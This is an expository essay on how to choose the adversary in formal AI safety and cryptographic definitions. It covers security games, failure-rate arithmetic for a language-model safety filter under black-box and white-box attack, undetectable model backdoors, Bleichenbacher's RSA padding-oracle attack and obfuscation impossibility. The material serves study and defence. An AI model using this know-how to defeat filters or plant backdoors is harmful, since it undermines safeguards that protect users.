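# Choosing the right adversary strength when formalizing AI safety properties

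## What an adversary assumption is

In cryptography and computer security, an adversary is the real or hypothetical party against which a definition requires a property to hold. It can be an eavesdropper on a telephone line, a customer probing a company's chatbot, or an unwritten algorithm that a mathematician imagines only to prove that it would fail. Researchers who want formal safety properties for artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea. They need it because a claim such as "The model does not explain how to make chlorine gas" is neither true nor false until someone specifies who is asking, how often they may ask, and whether they can read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. A threat model is the full statement of the adversary's knowledge, access, computing power, allowed actions and goal.

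Whoever writes the definition has to choose the adversary. If the adversary is too weak, the theorem may be correct but real attackers can still succeed. If it is too strong, there may be no system that satisfies the definition, or only systems too slow or too blunt to be useful. An adversary can also be as strong as the real one but have a different goal.

### Security games and advantage

Before 1982, cryptographers mostly proposed a scheme, waited for someone to break it, and patched it. Then Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy and proved that a scheme met the definition, assuming that a certain computation is hard. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway credits this change with making the field a science. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) writes that a definition in cryptography must specify what the adversary may do during the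 attack and when the attack succeeds. In *On Trust*, Goldwasser (2024) lists the steps of this approach and recommends them for machine learning: define the task, model the adversary, define security against that adversary, build something, and prove that it works.

The usual way to write all this down is a security game. A challenger runs the system honestly, an adversary interacts with it under stated rules, and a winning condition defines a break. Rogaway's first example is the pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random seed, of 100 bits say, into 200 bits meant to pass for random. The adversary is an algorithm D with a button. In game 1, each press makes the challenger pick a fresh random seed s and hand over G(s). In game 0, each press yields 200 truly random bits. D presses as often as it likes and then outputs 1 to bet on game 1, or 0 to bet on game 0. Its advantage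 is

Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0].

An algorithm that ignores the strings and guesses has advantage 0. If a coin toss decides which game to play, D names the right one with probability 1/2 + Adv(D)/2, so the advantage measures how much better D does than guessing. If a generator outputs 200 zeros for every seed, an algorithm that presses once and outputs 1 exactly when it sees 200 zeros has advantage 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is effectively 1, so the generator is worthless.

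The right baseline for an adversary's success can be something other than guessing. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, gives the two standard bounds on that success, one just above one half when the adversary has to tell two cases apart and one just above zero when it has to achieve something specific that would almost never happen by luck. AI systems sometimes fail even when nobody attacks them, so *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the failure rate without an attacker.

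The generator also shows why a definition needs a limit on computing power. With unlimited time, an adversary can break any G of this shape by pressing once, trying all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, and outputting 1 if any of them produces the string. It always outputs 1 in game 1, and does so in game 0 with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But 2¹⁰⁰ steps are out of reach in practice, so cryptographers require only that every *reasonable* adversary have *insignificant* advantage. The older, asymptotic approach lets the seed length grow, and defines reasonable as running in polynomial time and insignificant as shrinking faster than the inverse of any polynomial. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularised an alternative, concrete security, in which the theorem relates an adversary's resources to its advantage and the user decides what is good enough. Concrete security is useful here because it states the adversary's resources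 as a number that people can dispute.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A bound on advantage is one kind of guarantee that a system will behave well. Two others are widely used, and people often quote all three as "the" failure rate.

| Guarantee | Form | What has to be true of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a class of adversaries | Adv(A) ≤ δ for every adversary A in the class | Whoever attacks belongs to the class |
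| Average case over inputs | Pr[the system fails on x] ≤ η, for x from a distribution 𝒟 | Future inputs follow 𝒟 |
| Expected loss under a prior over attacker types | Σₜ pₜ · loss(t) ≤ λ, where type t turns up with probability pₜ | The probabilities pₜ are about right |

The prior over types comes from game theory. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) considers a guard who cannot be everywhere and commits to a randomised patrol, which robbers can watch before choosing a target. The guard knows only the probability of each type of robber. The algorithm looks for the patrol with the highest expected reward, assuming that each type responds with its own best move. It therefore averages only over types, and an attacker of any given type is still a full optimiser. At the time, the method was being tested for scheduling security at Los Angeles International Airport.

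In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016), a domain expert supplies the probabilities, and the paper concedes that assuming they are accurate is a strong assumption. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) develops a Bayesian approach in which the defender also puts a distribution over the attacker's own beliefs and preferences, and it rejects the standard assumption of a common prior as unrealistic. Both approaches differ from a Bayesian adversary, which is an attacker modelled by its own prior beliefs, such as someone who already has some idea of what a medical record contains.

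The forms can also be combined. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard measure of a classifier's robustness that takes the worst loss an attacker can cause by slightly changing each natural input, then averages these losses over the inputs. The attacker chooses the change but not the original input.

### A filter that fails once in a million

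Suppose a filter meant to block dangerous requests to a language model fails on a fraction η = 10⁻⁶ of the inputs people normally send.

An ordinary user meets a failure once per million queries on average. Now let a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, send a million independent random queries from the same distribution. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

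With three million queries, the chance of success is 95%. Against the same filter and with the same η, a white-box attacker, who can see the system's internals and use them to locate a failure, always succeeds with a single query.

The first figure is also the hardest to find by testing. A test of a thousand random queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure of this filter. Carlini and colleagues give the same arithmetic for a system that fails one time in a billion and a test of a million trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the filter would fail a thousand times daily even without an attacker.

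Jones and colleagues try to close that gap. They estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when sampled repeatedly, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. Their aggregate risk, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), is the formula above with a separate probability pᵢ for each query. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful, but it is still an average-case method. It assumes that test and deployment queries come from one distribution and that attackers do not adapt to what they see.

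The third kind of guarantee needs a guess about who is asking. Say 1% of queries come from white-box attackers who can locate failures and the rest from ordinary users. The overall failure rate is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1%,

ten thousand times η. An engineer who then makes the filter a thousand times better on ordinary traffic, without removing the last locatable failure, still has a failure rate of about 1%. If attackers send only one query in a million, though, the total is about two failures per million and the same improvement nearly halves it. So the answer hangs on a number about the population of attackers which nobody can read off the filter.

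The 63% figure also assumes an attacker who learns nothing from the model's replies. More capable black-box attackers use those replies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attacks that estimate a model's gradients (the directions in which small changes to an input alter the output fastest) from the confidence scores it returns, and others that need only the predicted labels. So 63% is what the simplest black-box strategy achieves with a million queries, while a worst-case guarantee would have to bound the best strategy. The calculation also assumes that failures are randomly located, which may not hold for a system that can choose where it fails.

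### The dimensions of strength

The attackers on the filter differed mainly in knowledge. An adversary assumption has several other dimensions, and authors do not always state them all.

Knowledge is what the adversary knows before it acts, and access is what it can read, query or change. White-box and black-box are the two ends of a range. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. NIST's list of attacker capabilities also includes control over some of the training data, its labels, the test inputs, the model's parameters or the source code. Someone who adds bad examples to a training set may never see the weights, which is a good reason to specify knowledge and access separately. A single property can also have a version for each level of access. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022),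 a backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. The algorithm gets a complete description of the model in the white-box version and can only query it in the black-box version.

Behaviour covers how the adversary acts within its powers. Goldwasser separates a merely curious adversary, who follows the rules and looks at everything it receives, from one who sabotages, and notes that protection against the first scales to larger computations. It also matters when the adversary chooses its targets. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, imagines an attacker who records all the encrypted traffic on a network, breaks into one machine, reads its key and messages, and uses them to decide which machine to break into next. The standard definitions do not settle whether this attacker learns only the messages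 sent to the machines it entered, because they concern a single key pair whose private key never leaks. The natural proof fails because it requires someone to fake the traffic before knowing the messages, and an ordinary ciphertext cannot later be made to decrypt to the right one. A special kind of encryption repairs the proof but requires extra interaction and fresh keys for every message. Damgård knew of neither an attack on ordinary encryption in this setting nor a proof that it was safe.

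An adversary assumption also specifies the adversary's goal. A company that sells malware detection may care a great deal when a malicious program passes as harmless and very little about the reverse, so an adversary who wins by causing any error is the wrong one for it. Authors sometimes choose a goal for mathematical convenience and say so. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) assumes an attacker who wants only to hurt the defender. The paper acknowledges that most real encounters are not like that, but in such games one can define help and harm precisely enough to prove something. The last part of the assumption is the adversary's prior beliefs, because a patient's neighbour can learn more from a published table than a stranger can.

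### Kerckhoffs's principle

Knowledge is one dimension of an adversary assumption, and security researchers have had a default for it since 1883, when August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security must rest on the choice of keys alone and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow the principle can still keep a design secret, as long as they assume the adversary knows it.

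Every secret is a point where a system can fail, so Petitcolas recommends having few secrets and making them easy to replace. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning by requiring that the defender can easily replace a leaked secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output of a neural network fails the second requirement, because anyone who knows what an output should have been can subtract it from the actual output to recover the vector.

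*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats white-box evaluation as in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Strictly, the principle covers the design, meaning the training method and the defence, and Carlini and colleagues hold that even a black-box threat model should assume the attacker knows the design. The weights are harder to classify. They might play the role of a key, but they are expensive to replace, since that takes at least some new training and possibly a whole new run. NIST calls the assumptions behind white-box attacks very strong and says the main reason to study these attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries. It calls black-box attacks the most practical. The white-box assumption is a precaution for a hosted model whose weights have not leaked, but it describes the attacker's actual access when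 anyone can download the weights.

### What carries over from one adversary to another

One adversary is at least as strong as another if it can use every strategy the other can.

A guarantee against a class of adversaries also covers every subset of that class. A bound that holds for all white-box attackers holds for black-box attackers, because a black-box attacker is equivalent to a white-box attacker who never looks at the model's internals. Rogaway makes the general point that a scheme that satisfies a strong definition also satisfies weaker ones. If a black-box attacker can defeat a defence, a white-box attacker with the same budget can too. But safety against black-box attackers is no evidence that the weights contain nothing an attacker could use, and a white-box attack may not be possible for someone who can only query the model.

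An impossibility result, like an attack, shows that some adversary in a class beats every defence. The result also holds for stronger adversaries, but may not hold for weaker ones. For example, no pseudorandom generator is secure against an adversary with unlimited time, yet cryptographers use generators constantly because the adversaries they worry about cannot try 2¹⁰⁰ seeds. When a proof shows that some safety property is unattainable, it therefore makes sense to check first which adversary the proof assumes.

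If no attacker type can cause a loss above δ, the expected loss is at most δ under every prior, so a worst-case bound holds even if the assumed probabilities are wrong. A bound on the average gives less protection, because a system with an expected loss of 1% can still fail every time against a type that makes up 1% of the traffic, as the filter did.

These rules apply only when one adversary contains the other. Often neither does, so strength is only a partial order. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sorts attackers by what they may submit, from content-preserving changes to a given input up to any input at all, and this scale is independent of what the attacker knows. Compare a white-box attacker who may only make tiny changes to a given photograph with a black-box attacker who may submit any image and has a million tries. Suppose one classifier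 never errs within a tiny distance of a real photograph but errs on a tenth of all other images. The white-box attacker fails, and the black-box attacker succeeds after about ten random tries. Suppose another classifier errs on only one image out of 2²⁰⁰, and that image is right beside the white-box attacker's photograph. The white-box attacker can find it from the weights, while random queries will practically never hit it. Neither attacker is stronger than the other, because each can defeat a classifier that is safe against the other.

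Carlini and colleagues conclude from this that if a defence's designers claim only that it withstands changes up to a stated size under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure is worthwhile research but does not break the defence.

### How to tell whether a definition was any good

Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, argues that definitions are "best evaluated retrospectively". The main example is the blockcipher, an algorithm that encrypts fixed-size blocks of data under a secret key; AES is the best known. In the accepted definition, the adversary may ask for the encryption of any blocks it likes and must then tell the results from those of a random permutation. Few real attackers have such freedom. Rogaway defends the definition on its record. AES seems to meet it, designers have built simple and provably good constructions on it, and weaker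 definitions have not proved useful for that. The paper describes such a powerful adversary as a thought experiment for measuring the cipher's worth, not as a portrayal of a real attacker.

Definitions also help expose bad designs. When the US National Security Agency proposed a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages at once, Rogaway broke it in less than a day and credited the break to having a definition of the goal in mind. But definitions can also be wrong. In 1995 Bellare and Rogaway published a definition of security for protocols that give two parties a shared session key. It required the adversary's last query to be the one that tests whether it can recognise the key. Charles Rackoff then found that a protocol could satisfy the definition and still be insecure in some applications that used the key. The adversary was slightly too weak, and the fix was to let it keep making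 queries after the test.

Rogaway judges a definition chiefly by how widely other researchers work with it and whether anything interesting comes of that work. That standard suits a research community better than it suits someone relying on the guarantee, who needs to know whether the assumed class of adversaries included the attackers who actually came. Rogaway recommends simple, pessimistic definitions for low-level primitives such as blockciphers, partly because they don't demand more there than anyone can efficiently build. Where they do, giving the adversary that much power produces a definition that nothing useful can satisfy.

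## Chosen-ciphertext attacks on RSA encryption

By the early 1990s, public-key encryption had a very pessimistic definition of security, in which the adversary can have almost any ciphertext decrypted on request. People who built real systems could reasonably doubt that an attacker would ever have this ability, until some web servers were found in 1998 to provide it by revealing one bit of information per request.

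The servers used RSA. The owner of an RSA key publishes a number n, the product of two large primes, and an exponent e, and keeps another exponent, d, secret. Anyone can encrypt a number m by computing c = mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The owner recovers m by computing cᵈ mod n. Someone who could factor n could work out d, so RSA is safe only while factoring is hard.

### The two games

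The weaker definition, security under chosen-plaintext attack, comes from Goldwasser and Micali's work of 1982. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, x₀ and x₁. The challenger secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it, and hands over the result y, the challenge ciphertext. The adversary then guesses which message is inside. Its advantage is

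2 · Pr[the guess is right] − 1.

A chosen-plaintext attack is so named because the public key lets the adversary encrypt any plaintext it chooses. Plain RSA already fails this game, because the adversary can encrypt x₀ and compare the result with y. Practical schemes therefore mix random padding into each message before encrypting it.

In the stronger game, the adversary may also send ciphertexts to the challenger and receive their decryptions. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai et al., 1998) defines two versions. In a non-adaptive, or "lunchtime", attack, the adversary can request decryptions only before it receives the challenge ciphertext y, as if it had used an unattended machine while the operator was out. In an adaptive attack, it can also request them afterwards, so it can base its requests on y. It may submit any ciphertext except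 y itself, since decrypting y would make the game trivial.

Matthew Green admits in his *Wonk post* (2018) that at first this looks like "a really stupid model", because someone who can get messages decrypted seems to have won already. The ban on decrypting y makes it look even stranger. Bellare and colleagues ask how an adversary could have a decryption device but be unable to use it on the one message it cares about. They answer that protocols for agreeing on session keys effectively create this situation, and that readers should not take the game too literally anyway.

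Plain RSA was known to be vulnerable to chosen-ciphertext attacks. To recover the plaintext m of a ciphertext c, the attacker picks a random s and asks for the decryption of c·sᵉ mod n, which looks unrelated to c. The answer is ms mod n, and dividing by s gives m. But this requires a device that returns whole plaintexts, so people often considered such weaknesses theoretical.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

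Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attack needs only one bit of information per request. The attack targeted the padding format in PKCS #1, the usual standard for RSA encryption. With a 1024-bit key, a padded message is 128 bytes long. It starts with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a 00 byte that marks the end of the padding, and the data.

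SSL 3.0, the protocol that protected web connections, used this format when a connection opened. The browser chose a random secret, padded it, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it. If the decrypted block had the wrong format, the server sent an alert and closed the connection; otherwise it continued. An attacker who sent made-up ciphertexts could never complete the connection, because the last step required knowing the secret, but by then the server had already revealed whether the block had the right format.

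Suppose the attacker has recorded a ciphertext c from someone else's connection and wants its plaintext m. Write B for 256¹²⁶, so that a block starts with 00 02 exactly when, read as a number, it is at least 2B and less than 3B. The attacker sends c·sᵉ mod n for various multipliers s. When the server accepts one, the attacker learns that ms mod n lies between 2B and 3B. So for some whole number r,

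(2B + rn)/s ≤ m < (3B + rn)/s.

Each acceptance confines m to one or more narrow intervals, and the attacker keeps only the parts that overlap with what earlier acceptances allow.

A small example shows how quickly the attacker can narrow the range. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that n is 1,000,000, that a valid block is a six-digit number starting with 02, and that the secret m is 23,456. At first the attacker knows only that m lies between 20,000 and 29,999. Multipliers from 2 to 33 can never give a valid block, so the attacker tries 34, 35 and so on. The server rejects everything until s = 129, because 129 × 23,456 = 3,025,824, which is 025,824 modulo n. Given the starting range, r can only be 3, so m must lie between 3,020,000/129 and 3,029,999/129. That reduces 10,000 candidates to 78. The attacker can now pick multipliers that have a good chance of success. 299 and 300 fail, but 342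 succeeds and leaves 29 candidates. Then 725 fails, and 726 succeeds and leaves 7.

The first phase took 96 queries and the next two steps took five. The real attack also makes most of its queries early. For a 1024-bit key, Bleichenbacher puts the chance that a random block has the right format at about 0.18 × 2⁻¹⁶, or one in 364,000. The attack needs about three blind searches, which take about 1.09 million queries, and then about 11,000 more queries to narrow the interval to a single number, for a total of roughly 2²⁰. Attacking a recorded message takes one fewer search because its padding is already valid. In tests with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys against a simulated server, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries.

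The attacker never factored n or learned d. RSA's hardness assumption held, but the encryption still failed because the server gave the attacker a form of access that the weaker security game leaves out.

Hal Finney tested three SSL servers on Bleichenbacher's behalf. One checked only the padding format. Another also checked the message length and version number, but sent different alerts for different errors, so the attack still worked. The third leaked no information. Bleichenbacher also warned that identical alerts might not be enough. If a server checks a signature only after the padding has passed, the attacker can infer from a slower rejection that the padding was valid.

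### Why a generous adversary covers unlisted leaks

Bleichenbacher's attacker was far weaker than the adversary in the adaptive game, who receives the entire plaintext every time. This gap made the definition useful. Suppose a server leaks some fact about each decrypted message, such as whether its format is right or whether its first byte is zero. An adversary who has the whole plaintext can work out that fact without the leak. Any attack that uses the leak therefore also works in the game, so a scheme that is secure in the game resists it, even if nobody predicted which fact the server would leak.

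The alternative is to give the adversary exactly the access that a particular application seems to allow. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a password protocol by Shai Halevi and Hugo Krawczyk that was analyzed this way. Halevi and Krawczyk's proof considered a single user and required only that the encryption resist a limited chosen-ciphertext attack. Maurizio Boyarsky constructed an encryption scheme that met this requirement but made the protocol insecure. An attacker could watch Alice log in, pose as a second user, and learn Alice's password from the server's responses. Koblitz and Menezes list full chosen-ciphertext security among the safety margins that protect against attacks left out of a model.

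The generous game also covers some other goals. Bellare and colleagues prove that a scheme secure under adaptive attack is also non-malleable, which means that nobody can turn y into a different ciphertext whose plaintext has a known relation to y's plaintext. An adversary who could do this could ask for the decryption of the new ciphertext and infer which message y contained.

The lunchtime game does not rule out attacks that alter the challenge ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues show this by modifying a scheme that is secure in that game. The new scheme encrypts each message twice, once normally and once with every bit flipped, and the receiver decrypts only the first half. It is still secure against lunchtime attacks, but anyone who swaps the two halves of a ciphertext gets a valid encryption of the flipped message. In the adaptive game, the adversary could have that ciphertext decrypted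 and recover the original message. PKCS #1 padding fails even the lunchtime definition.

### How the stronger padding fared

Bellare and Rogaway had already published a replacement in 1994, called optimal asymmetric encryption padding (OAEP), which uses hash functions to scramble the message with some random bits before RSA is applied. They aimed for plaintext awareness, where nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing what it contains. A decryption device is then of little use to an attacker, since it returns either something the attacker knew or an error. They treated the hash functions as perfectly random in their analysis. Victor Shoup found a gap in the original proof in 2001, and other cryptographers closed it for RSA that year. Version 2 of PKCS #1 uses OAEP, which Bleichenbacher's attack does not break.

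Also in 2001, James Manger found a chosen-ciphertext attack on a version of RSA with OAEP. In the game, every bad ciphertext produces the same answer, "invalid". Real software can reject a ciphertext at several points, and Manger's attack distinguishes them by the error message or the time until rejection. This is a side-channel attack, one that uses information from the physical or software behaviour of a system. The argument about unlisted leaks covers only facts that the adversary could compute from the output of decryption, and the point at which the software rejected the ciphertext is not such a fact.

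TLS, the protocol that secures the web (formerly SSL), kept the old padding for this step instead of switching to OAEP. It required servers to hide padding errors by continuing with a random secret. Every programmer who wrote a server then had to implement this correctly, without revealing the error through timing. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found variants of Bleichenbacher's flaw on major sites, including Facebook and PayPal, and named their attack ROBOT, for "Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat". Hubert Kario found timing versions in widely used software in 2023, 25 years after the original attack. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed RSA encryption from the opening exchange.

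Koblitz and Menezes trace a similar history for the part of the protocol that encrypts the data itself. In 2001 Krawczyk proved the security of TLS's method of combining encryption with a tamper-detecting tag, in a model without padding. In 2003 Brice Canvel and colleagues recovered plaintext by distinguishing rejections for bad padding from rejections for a bad tag. A 2006 revision removed most of the time difference between the two rejections, and its designers thought the remainder too small to exploit. A 2011 security proof assumed that decryption never reveals why it failed. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited the remaining time difference.

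### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at security definitions*, argue that even logically elegant definitions "fail to take into account many types of attacks". Side channels are their main example. Attackers have used them at least since the 1940s, but cryptographers made no serious attempt to model them until the 2000s. The best-known model, leakage resilience, lets the adversary learn a limited amount of secret information, such as half the bits of a private key. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can know whether a physical device stays within such a limit. Leakage-resilient schemes also tend to be more complicated, which creates new places to attack. They see no hope of a complete formal model of side channels and no option but ad hoc countermeasures.

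Some of their other examples do not involve leaks. In the standard definition for encryption under a shared secret key, the adversary submits a whole message and gets back a whole ciphertext. A smart card may instead encrypt one block at a time, so an attacker can look at each result before choosing the next block. Antoine Joux, Gwenaëlle Martinet and Frédéric Valette showed that a common way of chaining blocks is insecure against this attacker. The standard adversary could have any message encrypted, but it was still too weak because it had to choose the whole message before seeing any of the ciphertext.

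In the standard definition of security for digital signatures, which dates from 1984, the attacker's goal is forgery. This is the wrong goal for some uses. At the time, no one had a reason to claim another person's signature as their own, but an online lottery creates such a reason. If Alice signs the winning number and Bob then creates a key under which her signature also verifies, Bob can collect the prize without forging anything. In 2015, researchers found an attack of this type on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for websites, and its developers fixed the protocol before deploying it.

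Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, had already replied to an earlier article in which the pair criticised security proofs more generally. Goldreich argues that attackers act after the designer has finished and will look for whatever the designer did not expect, so the only justified assumptions about an adversary concern its computing power, not its strategy. A scheme with a security proof can still fail if the definition of security is inadequate. For example, a "cipher" that leaves every message unencrypted meets the requirement that nobody can recover the secret key. Goldreich also warns against dismissing attacks as contrived, because unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attack once seemed contrived and later harmed real systems.

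Goldreich is right about Bleichenbacher's attack, since a definition that assumed nothing about strategy covered it in advance. Manger's attack fits his view less well, because it needed no unusual computing power. Even a designer who assumes nothing about strategy has to decide what the adversary can observe, and in the chosen-ciphertext game it observes only outputs. Giving it more access of the same kind would not have helped, because it already receives every plaintext it asks for. Koblitz and Menezes therefore have the stronger argument on side channels, but their remedy also has a poor record. Web servers relied on an ad hoc countermeasure against Bleichenbacher's attack, and researchers were still finding broken versions of it in 2023.

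### AI-assisted cryptanalysis in 2026

The schemes discussed here also depend on factoring being hard, and no published AI result has made it easy for the key sizes in normal use. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software and factored an 896-bit number with about 30 GPU-years. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit keys, the larger size in Bleichenbacher's tests. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. AES also remains secure. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack at least 200 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts.

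Unpublished results may matter more. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. The New York Times has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to Tangermann (2026) in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hardness assumption from RSA's, but it has largely replaced RSA encryption in the opening exchange of web connections.

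## Program obfuscation and secure computation

The adversary in the chosen-ciphertext game is far stronger than most real attackers, yet schemes that resist it exist and run quickly. Program obfuscation and secure computation proved harder. The natural definition of hiding a program's workings turned out to be impossible to satisfy, so cryptographers adopted a weaker one. Protocols that protected joint computations against cheating participants existed but were too inefficient to use, so cryptographers turned to protocols that rely on the attacker's fear of being caught.

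### Virtual black-box obfuscation

An obfuscator is a compiler that turns a program into one that does the same job but that nobody can understand. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of someone who goes on vacation and wants a colleague to be able to read only their encrypted email about one urgent project. They could write a program that contains their decryption key, decrypts a message, and prints it only if it concerns the project. If an obfuscator could hide the key, they could safely give the colleague the obfuscated program.

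The formal definition comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, which first appeared in 2001. Write O(C) for the obfuscated version of a program C. O(C) must compute the same function as C and may be only polynomially larger. It must also be a "virtual black box": for every efficient adversary A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program C,

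|Pr[A outputs 1, given the code of O(C)] − Pr[S outputs 1, given only query access to C]|

is negligible. The simulator is an algorithm that has to do as well as the adversary with less access. A is a white-box adversary and S a black-box one, so the definition demands that reading the code be no more useful than running it.

A outputs a single bit, for example its answer to whether the key starts with a 1. The restriction is deliberate, because otherwise A could output O(C), which is a working copy of the program. No simulator could match that for a function that is hard to learn from queries. Barak and colleagues asked whether even the one-bit version was achievable.

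### The impossibility proof

Barak et al. (2001) proved that no obfuscator can meet the virtual black-box definition for every program, using programs that reveal a secret when someone runs them on their own code. The construction uses two random k-bit strings, a and b. Program C outputs b on input a, and k zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on a for a limited number of steps, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

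An adversary who has obfuscated versions of both programs runs D on C and gets 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambles the programs, because the scrambled C still outputs b on input a and the scrambled D still checks for that output. If the adversary instead runs D on a program Z that outputs zeros on every input, D returns 0 unless b is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. So the adversary can distinguish C from Z.

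A simulator that can only send queries almost never can. It has to guess a to get anything but zeros from C. It can send D programs of its own, but D outputs 1 only if one of them produces b on input a. It cannot send C to D because it has only C's answers, not its code.

Barak and colleagues built a single program that nobody can obfuscate by combining C and D and adding an input bit that selects which one to run. The adversary splits the program back into C and D and runs D on C. Circuits have fixed-length inputs, so the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues therefore modified D so that the adversary can test C even then.

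This adversary needs very little computing power. The theorem holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time and has to hide only one bit, and only from this adversary, whose method the designer knows in advance. Restricting the adversary to less computation would therefore not have made the definition satisfiable, because the problem was its comparison between someone who has the code and someone who doesn't.

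Barak and colleagues concede that their counterexample is somewhat contrived, but they extend it to more useful programs. They construct encryption and signature schemes that meet the standard security definitions, yet anyone can extract the secret key from any program that encrypts or signs with it. The result does not rule out obfuscating particular functions. In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, Goldwasser and Rothblum cite Ran Canetti's obfuscation of point functions, which output 1 on exactly one input, as a password check does. Canetti's work relies on a strong hardness assumption.

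### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker definition, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient adversary should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than negligible advantage. The adversary still gets the full code. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because C and Z compute different functions and the definition covers only pairs that compute the same one.

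This definition is easy to satisfy if running time doesn't matter, because the obfuscator can search for the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Equivalent programs of the same size then have identical obfuscated versions. But the output is an ordinary, readable circuit, and Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that this can reveal a great deal.

They therefore proposed best-possible obfuscation, a definition with a clearer meaning, under which anything that leaks from the obfuscated program also leaks from every equivalent program of similar size. They proved that the two definitions are equivalent for efficient obfuscators. Both give only a relative guarantee, so if every program for some function exposes a secret, the obfuscated one does too.

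This had no obvious use. In the email example, the obvious way to prove that the key stays hidden is to find an equivalent program that doesn't expose it. But Barak asks why anyone who had such a program wouldn't use it in the first place.

The way out is that the harmless program has to exist only in the proof. A small example uses the pseudorandom generator that stretches a 100-bit seed into 200 bits. Suppose a program contains a message m and a 200-bit string y, and outputs m only if the user enters a seed that the generator stretches into y. On any other input it outputs zeros. The owner made y from a random seed and kept the seed. To show that the obfuscated program hides m from everyone else, change it in two steps:

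1. Replace y with a truly random string. An efficient adversary cannot notice, because noticing would break the generator.
2. At most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings come from a seed, so the random y almost certainly has none, and the program outputs zeros on every input. Replace it with a program of the same size that always outputs zeros and doesn't contain m. The two are equivalent, so the adversary cannot tell their obfuscated versions apart.

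The adversary therefore learns no more about m from the original program than from the final one, which does not contain m. Nobody would use the final program in practice, because its owner could never recover m from it.

Sanjam Garg and five colleagues used a more elaborate argument of this kind in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (2013) to achieve functional encryption, the technical name for the selective decryption in the email example. The sender encrypts each message under two public keys and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. A program that checks the proof gives the same output on every input, whichever ciphertext it decrypts. An adversary therefore cannot tell which of the two secret keys the obfuscated program contains, and the security proof can switch between them.

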